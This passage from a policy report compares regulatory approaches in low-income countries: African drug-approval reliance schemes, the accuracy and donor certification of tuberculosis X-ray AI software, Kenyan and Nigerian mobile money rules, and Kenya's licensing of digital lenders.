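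None of these comparisons comes from an experiment. Companies choose which products to send through the schemes and may pick those with the best files. National regulators have also been improving on their own. Owusu-Asante, Darko and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of the review models and regulatory timelines of seven countries*, surveyed West African regulators, four of which supplied average approval times for 2023. The slowest averages for full reviews were 240 days for new drugs (Côte d'Ivoire) and 247 days for generics (Nigeria). In East Africa, the joint review and the national decision together take about 15 months. A company interested in only one country might do better to apply there directly.

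Joint recommendations don't always lead to registration either. Countries registered 152 of 235 products after ZaZiBoNa had assessed them, according to Niyibizi and colleagues.

The African Medicines Agency is meant to extend this cooperation to the whole continent. By early 2026, 32 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified its treaty, according to *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health*. The agency's joint reviews and inspections were still at an early or pilot stage.

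The listing pilot in the table began in 2023 as groundwork for the agency. Experts from several countries review a product together and publish a positive opinion, which national regulators can use in their own decisions. In *A Continental First*, Ismail and Gold describe the first five listings, made in March 2025. Ismail works for the African Union body that runs the pilot and Gold advises the Gates Foundation, which helps fund it, so their favourable account warrants some caution. One of the five was pembrolizumab, a cancer drug that the FDA first approved in 2014, so a country that waited for the listing would have approved it more than ten years after the FDA, even with a quick review.

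Faster reviews can't help with medicines that no company has applied to register. Niyibizi and colleagues cite a study that found 28% of essential medicines were unregistered in Kenya, 40% in Uganda and 50% in Tanzania. Most of the products on the three countries' registers were not essential medicines. Companies seem to apply where they expect sales, which may not be where the medical need is greatest. The study at least counted the missing products, which nobody has yet done for AI.

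### Why lenacapavir moved faster

Lenacapavir, an injection given every six months as PrEP (medicine taken to prevent HIV infection), reached African regulators much sooner than earlier products did. *Speeding up Access to PrEP* (2026), by the HIV prevention organisation AVAC, compares it with a daily pill, a vaginal ring and an older injection. The table uses AVAC's figures and shows how many years after its efficacy results each product reached later milestones, except in the last column, which counts from FDA approval.

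| Product | WHO recommendation | First African approval | First project | Ten African approvals, from FDA approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily pill (tenofovir and emtricitabine) | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Dapivirine ring | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.3 | No FDA approval |
| Cabotegravir injection | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Lenacapavir injection | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Cabotegravir is a better comparison for lenacapavir than the pill is, because many countries already used the pill to treat HIV and its approvals in the table are for a new use. Lenacapavir got its ten African approvals about two years faster than cabotegravir did.

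Gilead makes both tenofovir and lenacapavir, but it prepared earlier for lenacapavir. According to Roldão Santos, it began planning with WHO and the European Medicines Agency in 2024. It applied in South Africa in March 2025, while the European agency was still reviewing the drug under a programme for medicines intended for use outside Europe. When the European experts gave a positive opinion, WHO started the collaborative procedure, with eleven African countries included.

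South Africa followed its own national timetable and approved lenacapavir at the end of October 2025, about seven months after Gilead applied. Zambia approved it on 4 November after 12 working days, and Zimbabwe on 19 November after 18. All three approvals came within a month, so a regulator that receives an application early and has enough expert staff can do its own longer review without making patients wait much longer.

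AVAC's *Getting LEN Rollout Right* also credits coordination between funders, health ministries and community groups, including AVAC's own work. It isn't possible to say how much of the gain came from reliance and how much from Gilead applying earlier. But African countries kept prior approval throughout, so requiring it doesn't have to mean a wait of several years.

Approval doesn't guarantee that people can get the drug. A Global Fund agreement may supply two million people before cheaper generic versions arrive, but aidsmap's *Does six-monthly PrEP have a future* describes this as unlikely to be enough to change the course of the epidemic. AVAC expects regulators to approve the first generics about three years after the efficacy results, compared with seven years for cabotegravir.

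### What happens when bad medicines get through

Defenders of strict rules can point to very large harms from poor-quality medicines. WHO estimated in 2017 that about one in ten medical products in low- and middle-income countries was substandard or falsified. A substandard product fails to meet its quality standard, while a falsified one misrepresents what it is or where it came from. A model published with that estimate suggested that poor-quality malaria medicines could cause between 64,000 and 158,000 extra deaths a year in sub-Saharan Africa. The range is wide because nobody can count these deaths directly.

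In The Gambia in 2022, at least 66 children died of kidney injury in an outbreak that WHO linked to four cough and cold syrups imported from India. Laboratory tests found two poisonous industrial solvents in the syrups, diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol. Parents had no way to detect them, and by the time the children became ill, it was often too late to save them.

This is a strong argument for checking medicines, but not necessarily for longer reviews of manufacturers' files. A Gambian government inquiry found that the importer had never registered the syrups, so the country had a prior approval rule but failed to enforce it. A company that submits an excellent file can still sell a contaminated batch later. Regulators need inspectors and laboratories to catch that, and WHO now trains them to detect these two solvents. Staff who repeat the FDA's work on a new drug have less time to look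 for contaminated batches. Ahonkhai and colleagues recommended dropping duplicate tests and spending more on monitoring medicines already on sale.

Reviews of new applications stop some products. By October 2019, ZaZiBoNa had finished with 203 applications. It recommended against 20% of them, and companies withdrew another 24%. Nearly all the applications were for generics, where the main danger is a poorly made copy of a sound drug.

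These results give a rough idea of p, the chance in the earlier formula that a check stops a harmful product. The worked example set p at one in twenty, which would be about right if a quarter of the medicines that ZaZiBoNa rejected would have harmed patients. The true figure could be lower, since a regulator may reject a file because documents are missing, or higher if some of the withdrawn products were dangerous.

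A trusted check can also help honest manufacturers, as the lemons argument predicts. Prequalification lets aid agencies buy from less familiar companies with some confidence. *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030* (Blaschke, Lumpkin and Hartman, 2019) cites an outside assessment that found each dollar spent on the programme saved $30 to $40 in purchasing costs. Two of the three authors work for the Gates Foundation, which helps fund WHO's work in this area.

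Regulatory checks need not be slow. India licensed the meningitis vaccine MenAfriVac in 2009, WHO prequalified it, and African regulators quickly approved it in 2010 after WHO shared its reports. More than 215 million people received the vaccine, and meningitis cases fell sharply.

### How far this applies to software

Some of this experience should apply to AI tools. If every country requires a different application, developers will probably leave out the smaller markets, as drug companies did. A deadline will also do little good if the regulator doesn't have the staff to meet it, as happened with applications for bedaquiline.

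Software changes much more often than medicines do. A drug company needs permission to change a medicine or how it is made, and WHO's procedure sets a target of 30 working days for deciding on such changes. WHO says most approvals in practice take up to six months when regulators rely on an assessment done elsewhere, and several years when they don't. The developer of a clinical assistant might want to replace the underlying language model twice in a year. If each change needed a new approval, clinics could be left using an old version with known faults. A regulator could instead agree in advance which changes a developer may make and what tests the developer must run.

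Relying on a foreign review is also less safe for software than for medicines. It works for medicines because a regulator can confirm that the tablets are the same ones another country assessed. Identical software can perform differently in a new place if patients speak another language or clinicians keep briefer notes. A regulator in a rich country might also not have objected to the extra laboratory tests that a language model recommended in Nigeria.

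Because software costs almost nothing to copy, approval could be the largest cost of offering an existing tool in another country. A fee is therefore more likely to keep out a small developer than a drug company, which has to pay for manufacturing and transport anyway. But users can download an unapproved app without going through customs, which adds to the problem of weak enforcement described earlier.

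Drugs and AI health tools differ most in how much evidence exists before anyone applies for approval. Companies often spend more than a decade developing and testing a drug, so a year of review adds perhaps a tenth to the total, and the regulator has plenty of trial results. A small team can build a health chatbot in a few months, so a year of review could take longer than building it. The team may have no trial to submit, and the regulator would often have no foreign assessment to rely on. Diagnostic software is a partial exception, because regulators already approve some of it as a medical device, including AI that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis.

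## AI that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis is probably the clearest case of medical AI that poor countries already use widely and regulators treat as a medical device. Checking such software seems well worthwhile, since three of the twelve products in a recent independent comparison did much worse than the best ones. But for developers who want to sell to donor-funded health programmes, the most important approval often comes from a regulator in a rich country.

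### From X-ray to referral

Tuberculosis is curable, yet about 3.1 million of the estimated 10.6 million people who fell ill with it in 2022 went undiagnosed. X-rays can reveal the disease in people who have no symptoms, but someone has to read them. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, low-income countries have about 900 radiologists between them, or roughly one per million people.

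The software, known as computer-aided detection, gives each X-ray a score, usually from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. A higher score means stronger signs of tuberculosis. The score is not the chance that the person has the disease, and according to *Beyond overall accuracy*, different products do not share a common scale. Each health programme therefore has to choose a threshold for the product it uses. People whose X-rays score above the threshold go on to a sputum test, which looks for the bacteria, and the others usually don't.

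A low threshold catches more cases but sends more healthy people for an unnecessary follow-up test. Sensitivity is the percentage of people with tuberculosis whom the software refers, and specificity is the percentage of people without it whom the software does not refer. WHO's targets for this kind of screening test are 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

Suppose a programme screens 9,000 people, 2% of whom have tuberculosis. A product that exactly met both targets would refer 162 of the 180 people with the disease, along with 2,646 people without it. About one in 17 of those referred would have tuberculosis. A programme short of sputum tests might reasonably choose a higher threshold and accept missing more cases.

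### Twelve products, one set of X-rays

In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) tested 12 commercial software products on X-rays from 774 people in South Africa, 258 of whom had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. The researchers ran the software themselves, and the developers could not have trained it on the images.

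The table compares the products at a specificity of about 70%, so that they all raise a similar number of false alarms. The last column applies each product's sensitivity to the 180 people with tuberculosis in the example above.

| Product | Company's country | Sensitivity | Cases missed out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | South Korea | 89.5% | 19 |
| Nexus | South Africa | 88.8% | 20 |
| qXR | India | 86.8% | 24 |
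| JF CXR-2, ChestEye, InferRead, Xvision and Genki | China, Lithuania, China, Romania and India | 84.5% to 86.4% | 24 to 28 |
| CAD4TB | Netherlands | 81.0% | 34 |
| TiSepX-TB | South Korea | 77.5% | 40 |
| XrayAME | Belgium | 68.6% | 57 |
| RADIFY | South Africa | 43.4% | 102 |

At this setting, RADIFY found about as many cases as asking people whether they had symptoms, which identified only 110 of the 258 people with tuberculosis. A programme that used RADIFY instead of qXR would miss 78 more cases for every 9,000 people screened. Like Akerlof's car buyers, who cannot tell a good car from a bad one, the programme's managers might never find out, because people who get a false all-clear go home without a sputum test.

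South African companies made both RADIFY, the weakest product, and Nexus, one of the two strongest. Nexus uses a model from Google Research and had only just entered the market when it was added to the study in December 2023. A buyer who distrusted all local software would have avoided RADIFY but also missed Nexus.

A standard that failed the bottom three would stop one product in four, compared with one in twenty in the worked example. The share depends on where the regulator sets the threshold, and TiSepX-TB performed almost as well as CAD4TB, an earlier version of which WHO had already reviewed. The share might also be higher among untested products. Three of the 13 companies the researchers invited declined to take part.

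The study was too small to rank the mid-performing software products reliably. It also left out people who had no symptoms and whose X-rays looked clear to the survey's doctors, because these people had not had a sputum test. Some of them may have had tuberculosis that the software would miss too, so Qin and colleagues expect accuracy to be lower in the general population.

### Why a threshold has to be set locally

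An earlier evaluation found that CAD4TB caught 90% of cases at a threshold of 50 out of 100. When Qin and colleagues applied the same threshold to the same version in South Africa, it caught only 64%, and they had to lower the threshold to 3 to reach 90%. In the example, a programme that used the published threshold of 50 would miss 65 of the 180 people with tuberculosis, compared with 18 at a threshold of 3.

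Other products had similar problems. At a threshold of 0.5, which some manufacturers recommend, ChestEye and XrayAME caught fewer than half of cases, while Nexus caught 89%.

The right threshold can differ between patients at the same clinic. Old tuberculosis leaves scars that look like new disease. To catch 90% of cases, qXR needed a threshold of 0.34 for people who had previously had tuberculosis and 0.14 for everyone else. At 0.34, it still wrongly referred two thirds of the people with past tuberculosis who were not currently ill. Nearly every product was less accurate for older people. Accuracy was also generally lower for people with HIV, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

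Approval in Europe can't solve this problem, because a European regulator doesn't know what threshold a clinic in Lesotho or Bihar will choose. WHO advises programmes to try the software on their own patients first, and a 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, was written to help them do it. In *Validation of several TB-CAD chest-X-ray applications in individuals with presumptive TB*, researchers in Delhi tested qXR and six other products at local health centres to choose a product and threshold before deployment.

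This is a pre-deployment assessment, and the health programme, not the developer, carries it out. The programme has to repeat it when the product changes substantially, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026). A small developer may avoid most of the direct cost, but a programme with few staff has good reason to stay with the product it has already tested.

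### How CAD4TB and qXR reached the market

Both products obtained a European CE mark, which indicates that a product conforms to European law, and this got them into WHO's first review. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, its experts considered independent evaluations of CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit, the only products with a CE mark by January 2020. The experts did not know which results belonged to which brand, and concluded that the software was about as accurate as human readers.

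In March 2021, WHO recommended software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis as an alternative that programmes could use in place of a human reader for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation also covered any other product that did at least as well in outside tests.

| Step | CAD4TB (Delft Imaging, Netherlands) | qXR (Qure.ai, India) |
|---|---|---|
| European CE mark | By January 2020 | By January 2020 |
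| Version in WHO's first review | 6 | 2 |
| WHO recommendation | March 2021 | March 2021 |
| First offer through the Global Drug Facility | Included | Not included |
| Global Fund list, March 2025 | Included | Included |
| Price agreement of July 2026 | Included | Not included |

The Stop TB Partnership's Global Drug Facility, which supplies national tuberculosis programmes, initially offered CAD4TB for $16,700 and InferRead for $5,000. These prices included a permanent licence, hardware, installation, training and a year of support. InferRead was not among the three products WHO had reviewed, so a product evidently did not need that review to be sold.

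WHO itself did not rule on newer products until 2025. It invited manufacturers to apply in 2024, and FIND, a diagnostics organisation in Geneva, tested their software. An advisory group considered the results in January 2025, and in June WHO announced that six products had met its standard (EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reprints the announcement). The announcement doesn't give the number of applicants, so it doesn't show how many products failed to meet the standard.

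In August 2025, WHO's *TB research and innovation* (2025) counted 17 products beyond those six. Some were certified and ready for sale, while others were awaiting certification or still in development. Certification therefore doesn't guarantee WHO's endorsement, but the count doesn't show which step holds most developers back.

The Global Drug Facility is choosing suppliers again. Its purchasing agent's *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026) invited developers to submit documents between 23 July and 31 December 2026. Developers that meet the quality and technical requirements can bid in a later round, and successful bidders may get a long-term agreement and a place in the catalogue. A start-up would have to wait through this process without knowing whether it would sell anything.

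### The buyer as regulator

The Global Fund, which pays for much of the world's work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, has its own rules about what its money can buy. The Global Fund's *Summary of Changes* (2024) describes how it extended its quality policy to all medical devices in April of that year. A device in the two higher-risk classes must now have one of the following:

- prequalification by WHO;
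- authorisation by a regulator in the United States, the European Union, Japan, Canada or Australia;
- authorisation by another regulator that WHO has formally listed as reliable;
- a recommendation from the Global Fund's expert panel.

Developers' practical choices are limited. The Global Fund's *Medical Devices and Core Personal Protective Equipment* describes WHO prequalification for medical devices as still being set up and the expert panel's permission as time-limited. The manufacturer also needs to meet ISO 13485, an international quality management standard, or an equivalent.

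The Global Fund's *List of eligible X-rays systems and CAD/AI software for TB Screening* (2025) contains three software products: CAD4TB, InferRead and qXR. All three qualified through a rich-country regulator. The only African company on the list, Vertice Healthcare of South Africa, sells a portable X-ray machine.

Not every product missing from the list was kept out by the rule. Lunit came first in the South African comparison and had a CE mark by January 2020, but it isn't on the list either. The Global Fund says that the list is incomplete and that programmes may buy other products if they can show that they comply. Still, a busy purchasing officer has good reason to choose from the list.

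WHO prequalification might not help small developers much, even once it is available. A draft specification from WHO (2024) would require developers to submit documents under about 50 headings, 12 of them on the software alone. These would include evidence on clinical performance and cybersecurity, and proof that a regulator or its representative had authorised the same version for sale. WHO would accept various kinds of proof, but the draft's examples of product approvals all come from the same five rich-country authorities.

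These requirements work much like prior approval, although no parliament in the countries concerned voted for them. Some companies from poorer countries have met them, since qXR and Genki are both Indian and both have rich-country approval. But DeepTek, which makes Genki, isn't a small developer, and has software at more than 2,000 healthcare sites.

Donors have good reasons to ask for outside approval, since they spend public money in many countries and can't easily inspect every product themselves. But a product like Nexus could perform well on African patients and still need a certificate from elsewhere. Donors could count a strong result in an independent local test towards eligibility, while still requiring evidence that the developer can fix faults and protect patients' data.

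### National law

Programmes funded by the Global Fund must also obey national medical device law, which varies widely. Nigeria's food and drug registration law also covers medical devices and forbids their sale without registration, a form of prior approval. South Africa's 2016 regulations require companies that make, import or distribute devices to hold a licence. India has regulated medical software as a device since April 2020, with requirements that depend on the software's risk class.

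Kenya also regulates medical devices, but its regulator treated AI Consult as out of scope. AI Consult only advised clinicians, whereas tuberculosis software can replace the person who reads the X-ray. WHO's draft specification makes a similar distinction by excluding products that only assist a human reader.

National law may be the only binding rule for a private hospital spending its own money, but for a programme funded by the Global Fund, the foreign certificate is often harder to avoid than national law. If Kenya stopped regulating medical software, programmes there still couldn't use Global Fund money to buy a higher-risk product without one of the four kinds of approval. Repealing the national legislation that critics blame for keeping local health tools out of public clinics could therefore change little.

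### Price and the value of waiting less

Cost, as well as approval, is an obstacle to wider use. *World Development Report 2026* mentions "regulatory hurdles" for AI imaging but discusses cost in much more detail. CHAI (2026), a health charity that negotiates prices, reports that by 2026 many programmes' licences had expired, donors had cut their funding, and suppliers were charging $7,000 to $12,000 a year for each X-ray machine. In July, CHAI and the funding agency Unitaid announced that CAD4TB and Genki would cost $2,500 to $2,850 instead. The price covers unlimited scans, installation, training and updates for public and non-profit buyers in 138 countries.

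The lower price helps patients but makes it harder for new developers to cover compliance costs. A start-up that matched it and supplied ten machines would earn about $25,000 a year. After paying the hypothetical $20,000 compliance cost from the earlier example, it would have about $5,000 left for training and support. A company with 1,000 machines would spend less than 1% of its income on the same compliance cost.

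How much a delayed product harms patients depends on what the clinic would do without it. An Indian government assessment in Maharashtra found that qXR was cheaper and more accurate than radiologists. But in Nigeria, adding AI-assisted X-rays to a symptom check at lung health camps detected only eight more cases and made screening considerably more expensive. A delay there would have harmed some patients, but the same money might have done more good elsewhere.

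A delay could be much more harmful where X-ray machines already exist but nobody can read the images. If the first accurate product is delayed there, patients may go without any reading at all. Delaying another product matters less once several good ones are available, because patients mostly lose the benefits of competition.

### Europe's stricter device law

Because donors rely on European approval, a change in European law can affect clinics in low-income countries. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts most diagnostic software in classes that need a certificate from an outside body. Under the older law, many software makers could declare their own products compliant.

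CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit all had CE marks more than a year before the regulation applied, so they probably entered WHO's first review under the older, easier rules. European lawmakers later gave many existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to meet the new rules, but new products get no such extension. So if outside certification is slow or expensive, it gives established products an advantage in Africa and Asia as well as in Europe.

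The European Commission has since proposed simplifying the regulation, and the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* describes the proposals as far-reaching. Simpler rules could help small developers in poorer countries if donors still accept the certificate. But if certification became much less demanding, donors might reasonably ask for more evidence.

The number of tuberculosis products has not fallen since the regulation took effect. In 2021, Qin and colleagues found eight products on one market list and five more companies on another, and by May 2024 there were 16 products on sale. This is weak evidence that the regulation did little damage, because the figures include products sold outside Europe and leave out any that developers abandoned. A better study would follow products that lost or never obtained a European certificate under the regulation, and record whether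 African and Asian programmes stopped buying them and what they used instead.

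## Mobile money and digital loans in Kenya and Nigeria

Kenya had few laws covering mobile money or loan apps when they were introduced. In 2007 the central bank let a telephone company launch the payment service M-Pesa without a banking licence, and within seven years most adults were using mobile money. Loan apps followed in the mid-2010s. The central bank had no power to license them until the end of 2021, and by then borrowers were complaining of high charges and public shaming. Nigeria kept telephone companies out of mobile money for years, and few people used it.

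### What the central bank asked of M-Pesa

An M-Pesa customer hands cash to a local agent, such as a shopkeeper, and gets the same amount as a balance on their phone. They can send it by text message to someone else, who can collect cash from another agent. *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (Muthiora, 2015) reports that only 26% of Kenyan adults had access to formal financial services in 2006, and that banks were closing rural branches because they cost too much to run.

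Kenyan law allowed only licensed banks to take deposits. The central bank's lawyers decided that M-Pesa balances were not deposits, because Safaricom, the telephone company behind the service, would not lend or invest the cash. A team from the banking, payments, supervision and legal departments reviewed the application, and Safaricom demonstrated the product to them. The company ran a pilot in Thika, north-east of Nairobi, and changed M-Pesa from a way to repay small loans into a way to send money.

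In February 2007 the central bank sent Safaricom a letter saying that it did not object to the launch. The service came with several safeguards:

- Customers' cash went into a trust account at a commercial bank, where Safaricom could not spend it and its creditors could not claim it.
- Every shilling of electronic money had to match a shilling in that account.
- The size of each payment, the amount a customer could send in a day and the balance on a phone all had upper limits.
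- Safaricom had to follow strict policies against money laundering.
- It also had to report to the central bank every month, including on balances that customers had left untouched, so that officials could see whether people were using M-Pesa as a savings account.

M-Pesa effectively needed prior approval, although people often credit its success to a lack of regulation. The central bank wrote conditions for that one product instead of waiting for a general law. Muthiora was writing for the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, and Safaricom staff reviewed the text, so its praise for both the company and the regulator deserves some skepticism, but its list of safeguards is more credible.

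Banks complained that telephone companies could serve customers through agents while banks could not, and they lobbied for stricter rules. The acting finance minister ordered an audit, which cleared M-Pesa in January 2009. By then Kenyans had opened about 5 million accounts. Parliament later let banks use agents too, which addressed their fairest complaint without restricting M-Pesa.

The general rules came in August 2014. According to Greenacre's *Regulating Mobile Money* (2018), they had 60 provisions on matters such as capital, governance and reporting, and were much more demanding than the original letter. If Safaricom had needed to wait for them, M-Pesa would have launched more than seven years late.

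Mobile money did carry risks. Greenacre describes a 2012 fraud at MTN Uganda in which thieves took money from customers' accounts. But heavier rules can push providers out. Celpay, a Zambian service, closed in 2014 because it could no longer comply with the law.

### Why Nigeria fell behind

Mobile money began in Nigeria in February 2011, nearly four years after M-Pesa started in Kenya. Nigeria's central bank let both banks and independent payment companies run services, although its approach is often called "bank-led". It excluded telephone companies, which already had shops, agents and millions of customers.

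The table draws mainly on Evans and Pirchio (2015), in *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite*.

| | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Who could run a service | Banks and others, including telephone companies | Banks and others, except telephone companies |
| Use about two years after launch | 40% of adults used M-Pesa to send money | 7.5% of adults had registered |
| Active users, as a share of mobile phone users | 39.9% after seven years | 0.3% after two years |
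| Agents per 10,000 adults | 48 after seven years | 4 after two years |
| Number of services | 7 | 19 |
| Identity checks | Full check for every account | Lighter checks for small accounts |
| Bank branches per 100,000 adults | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Mobile subscriptions per person | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Average yearly income per person | $1,316 | $3,082 |

Several other explanations for the difference between Kenya and Nigeria are weak. Nigeria had about as many phones and bank branches per person as Kenya. Its formal identity rules were more lenient, but that helps only people with the right documents, and national identity cards were much more common in Kenya.

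Low public awareness can't be the whole explanation either. People who had registered already knew about the service, yet only about one in 18 registered users in Nigeria was active, compared with nearly half in Kenya.

The shortage of agents is a better explanation, but the rule may have caused that shortage. Shopkeepers won't keep cash ready for a service with few customers, and customers won't join a service with few agents. A telephone company can break this deadlock because it already sells airtime through thousands of shops.

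Safaricom's size also helped. It was Kenya's largest mobile operator, and a payment service is more useful when most of a customer's relatives are on the same network. No Nigerian operator was as dominant. But mobile money also took off in Tanzania, where several operators ran competing services. Growth there took at least three years to speed up, compared with 11 months in Kenya, so a dominant operator may speed up adoption but isn't essential.

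Nigeria changed course in 2018, when its central bank created a licence for "payment service banks" that subsidiaries of telephone companies could hold. The two largest operators, MTN and Airtel, received final approval in 2022. By then, independent companies such as OPay and PalmPay had built large agent networks. MTN and Airtel therefore faced competition that Safaricom never had, so their results can't show what would have happened if Nigeria had let them in ten years earlier.

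The Nigerian rule let small developers in but kept out the large firms most likely to succeed. This left the market to 19 services, some of them run by independent companies. Kenya's central bank offered later applicants the same terms as Safaricom, and six services were operating by the end of 2010, including two that did not belong to a telephone company. Light rules let small firms enter the market but did not give them much chance of leading it. M-Pesa still handled 80% of the volume of Kenya's electronic payments in 2015, according to Greenacre.

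### The pattern across 22 countries

Evans and Pirchio compared 14 countries in Africa, five in Asia and three in Latin America. They chose the sample to include roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, then judged how much mobile money had grown in each country and how heavy the rules were. Heavy rules typically meant that a bank had to lead the service, often with strict identity checks and limits on who could be an agent. Three countries had too little data or history to classify.

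| Outcome | Relatively light rules | Relatively heavy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth | 7 | 1 |
| Slow growth | 1 | 2 |
| Failure | 1 | 7 |

If rules made no difference, a split this lopsided between rapid growth and failure would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Evans and Pirchio conclude that heavy regulation is "generally fatal" to mobile money.

That claim is too strong, because Evans and Pirchio made their judgements knowing which countries had succeeded. The cases are also not independent, since several successes were near Kenya and involved the same telephone companies. The successful countries were much poorer too, with a median income of $1,007 per person, compared with $2,296 where mobile money failed. People with no bank nearby have more use for M-Pesa, and the governments of poorer countries may be readier to try light rules because they have less to lose. Evans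 and Pirchio acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects.

M-Pesa failed in South Africa, where rules required a bank to lead the service. It is hard to tell how much the rules contributed, because more than half of South African adults already had a bank account, so many had less need for M-Pesa.

Côte d'Ivoire and Burkina Faso are a more revealing comparison because the same regional regulation covers both and their first mobile money services opened in the same month, December 2008. After five years, 55% of adults in Côte d'Ivoire had registered. Burkina Faso counts as a failure, but the only usage figure for it, 0.7% of adults, dates from two years after launch. Growth in Côte d'Ivoire took 45 months to speed up, so it might also have looked like a failure at two years. In both countries, allowing telephone companies to offer mobile money was not enough to produce quick success.

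A larger survey is consistent with the main result. In *What Regulatory Frameworks Are More Conducive to Mobile Banking?*, Gutierrez and Singh used answers from about 37,000 people in 35 countries and found that mobile banking was more common where the rules supported it, including among people without bank accounts. This is still a correlation, and governments may write supportive rules because a service is already popular.

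Nigeria's ban on telephone companies offering mobile money likely deprived its people of several years of useful payment services, but the evidence doesn't support a precise estimate of how many more people would have signed up without the ban.

### Did M-Pesa reduce poverty?

The share of Kenyan adults with access to formal finance rose from 26% in 2006 to 67% in 2013. Some of this increase comes from the surveys counting mobile money as formal finance. But the share using banks and similar closely supervised institutions also rose, from 15% to 33%, so M-Pesa did not drive people away from banks, as the banks had feared it would.

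The best-known estimate of M-Pesa's effect on living standards comes from *The Long-run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016), by the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack. They compared households that had gained many nearby agents with households that had gained few, and estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of poverty. Many women had moved from farming into business.

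This is a large benefit for a payment service, but the finding assumes that agents did not choose places that were about to prosper anyway. Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere argued in *Is Fin-tech the New Panacea for Poverty Alleviation and Local Development?* (2019) that the study ignored how often small businesses fail or take customers from their neighbours, and overlooked the growth of household debt.

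The study's use of household spending partly answers the first objection, because that measure should reflect the failure of a business in the same household, though it would miss losses to competitors who lived elsewhere. The objection about debt is harder to answer, because M-Pesa made it cheap to lend small sums to strangers and collect repayments by phone.

### Loan apps before and after the law

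Companies that lent by phone did not need the central bank's permission if they took no deposits. Borrowers complained of high charges, misuse of their personal data and lenders who reported tiny debts to credit bureaus, which could block later borrowing. Some lenders copied the contacts from a borrower's phone and messaged relatives and colleagues to shame the borrower into paying.

Parliament responded with a law that took effect on 23 December 2021. The law gave the central bank three months to write rules and lenders another six months to apply for a licence, according to a High Court case published by Kenya Law (2022).

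The rules from the Central Bank of Kenya (2022) combine three of the kinds of requirement described at the start. A lender needs a licence to operate, prior approval for each new loan product or change in its pricing model, and clear disclosure of the full cost to borrowers. They also deal directly with the abuses:

- Lenders may not threaten borrowers, post their details online or message their contacts to shame them.
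- They may not report a bad debt of 1,000 shillings (about $8) or less to a credit bureau, and must warn the borrower before reporting a larger one.
- Once a borrower stops paying, the interest a lender can recover cannot exceed the amount of the loan still outstanding. Someone who defaults on 1,000 shillings would owe at most 2,000, plus reasonable collection costs.

The official fees are low. A lender pays 5,000 shillings to apply and 20,000 shillings a year for the licence, or about $190 in the first year. That is 25 shillings per loan if the lender makes 1,000 loans that year. The rules set no minimum capital, so a small company does not need to set aside a large sum before it starts.

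The paperwork is a bigger burden. The application list has 22 items, including an independent check of the computer systems, policies on data protection and money laundering, and an agreement with a telephone company or other service provider. Every director and senior officer must supply a police certificate, a tax certificate and a credit report. The last item is any other information the central bank may require, which makes it hard to know when an application is complete.

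The central bank has 60 days to grant a licence to a qualified applicant, but the 60 days begin only once the application is complete. The rules do not treat a missed deadline as approval.

### Four years of licensing

The first figures come from the law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *Central Bank of Kenya alert on digital credit provider licensing*. Later ones come from Kipruto's *CBK licenses 27 more digital credit providers* (2025), the Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) and Capital FM Kenya's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026).

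| Date | Applications since March 2022 | Licences granted | Licences per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 288 | 10 | 3 |
| September 2025 | More than 700 | 153 | Under 22 |
| July 2026 | More than 800 | 252 | Under 32 |
| October 2026 | More than 900 | 281 | Under 32 |

The central bank does not report an average waiting time. It had granted 153 licences in total by September 2025, so at least 135 of the 288 companies that applied by the 2022 deadline still had no licence three years later. Some may have withdrawn or failed the checks, and the bank says that most pending applications lack documents.

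The central bank's licensing has since sped up, from about two licences a month between September 2022 and June 2025 to about 12 a month from then until October 2026. The bank might have learned to review applications faster, or applicants might have learned what to send.

Long reviews favoured established lenders, including any abusive ones, over newcomers that had done nothing wrong. Companies that were already lending in 2022 and applied on time could keep lending while the central bank considered their applications. More than 600 applications arrived after the deadline, and the rules gave those companies no right to lend while they waited. A shorter deadline for reviewing newcomers' applications, or a temporary licence with a cap on how much they could lend, would have been fairer.

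### Who left, and whether borrowers gained

Nobody has published how many lenders closed because of the law, or how many of those were small and how many were abusive. The central bank's announcements give the number of applications and licences but not of refusals or withdrawals. A company with no compliance staff and a company with something to hide would both have trouble with the application, and both would disappear from the figures.

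Some signs suggest that small firms can get licensed. The first three companies listed in the Central Bank of Kenya's *Directory of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) all give free Gmail addresses, which large lenders would be unlikely to use. The continuing flow of applications is also some evidence that licensing has not deterred most potential applicants, although it does not show how many never applied.

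Outstanding digital loans from licensed companies in Kenya nearly doubled from 55.2 billion shillings in December 2024 to 110.1 billion a year later, according to Capital FM Kenya's *CBK: Digital loans nearly double to Sh110.1bn in 2025* (2026). By June 2026 they had reached 153.8 billion shillings, or about $1.18 billion, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026).

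The total amount on loan can rise without anyone borrowing more, because companies that were already lending while they waited for a licence are counted only once they get it. The number of licensed lenders rose from 85 to 195 during 2025, and the average amount on loan per lender fell by about 13%. The figures make it hard to argue that licensing has shut down digital credit, but they can't show how much larger or smaller the market would be without it.

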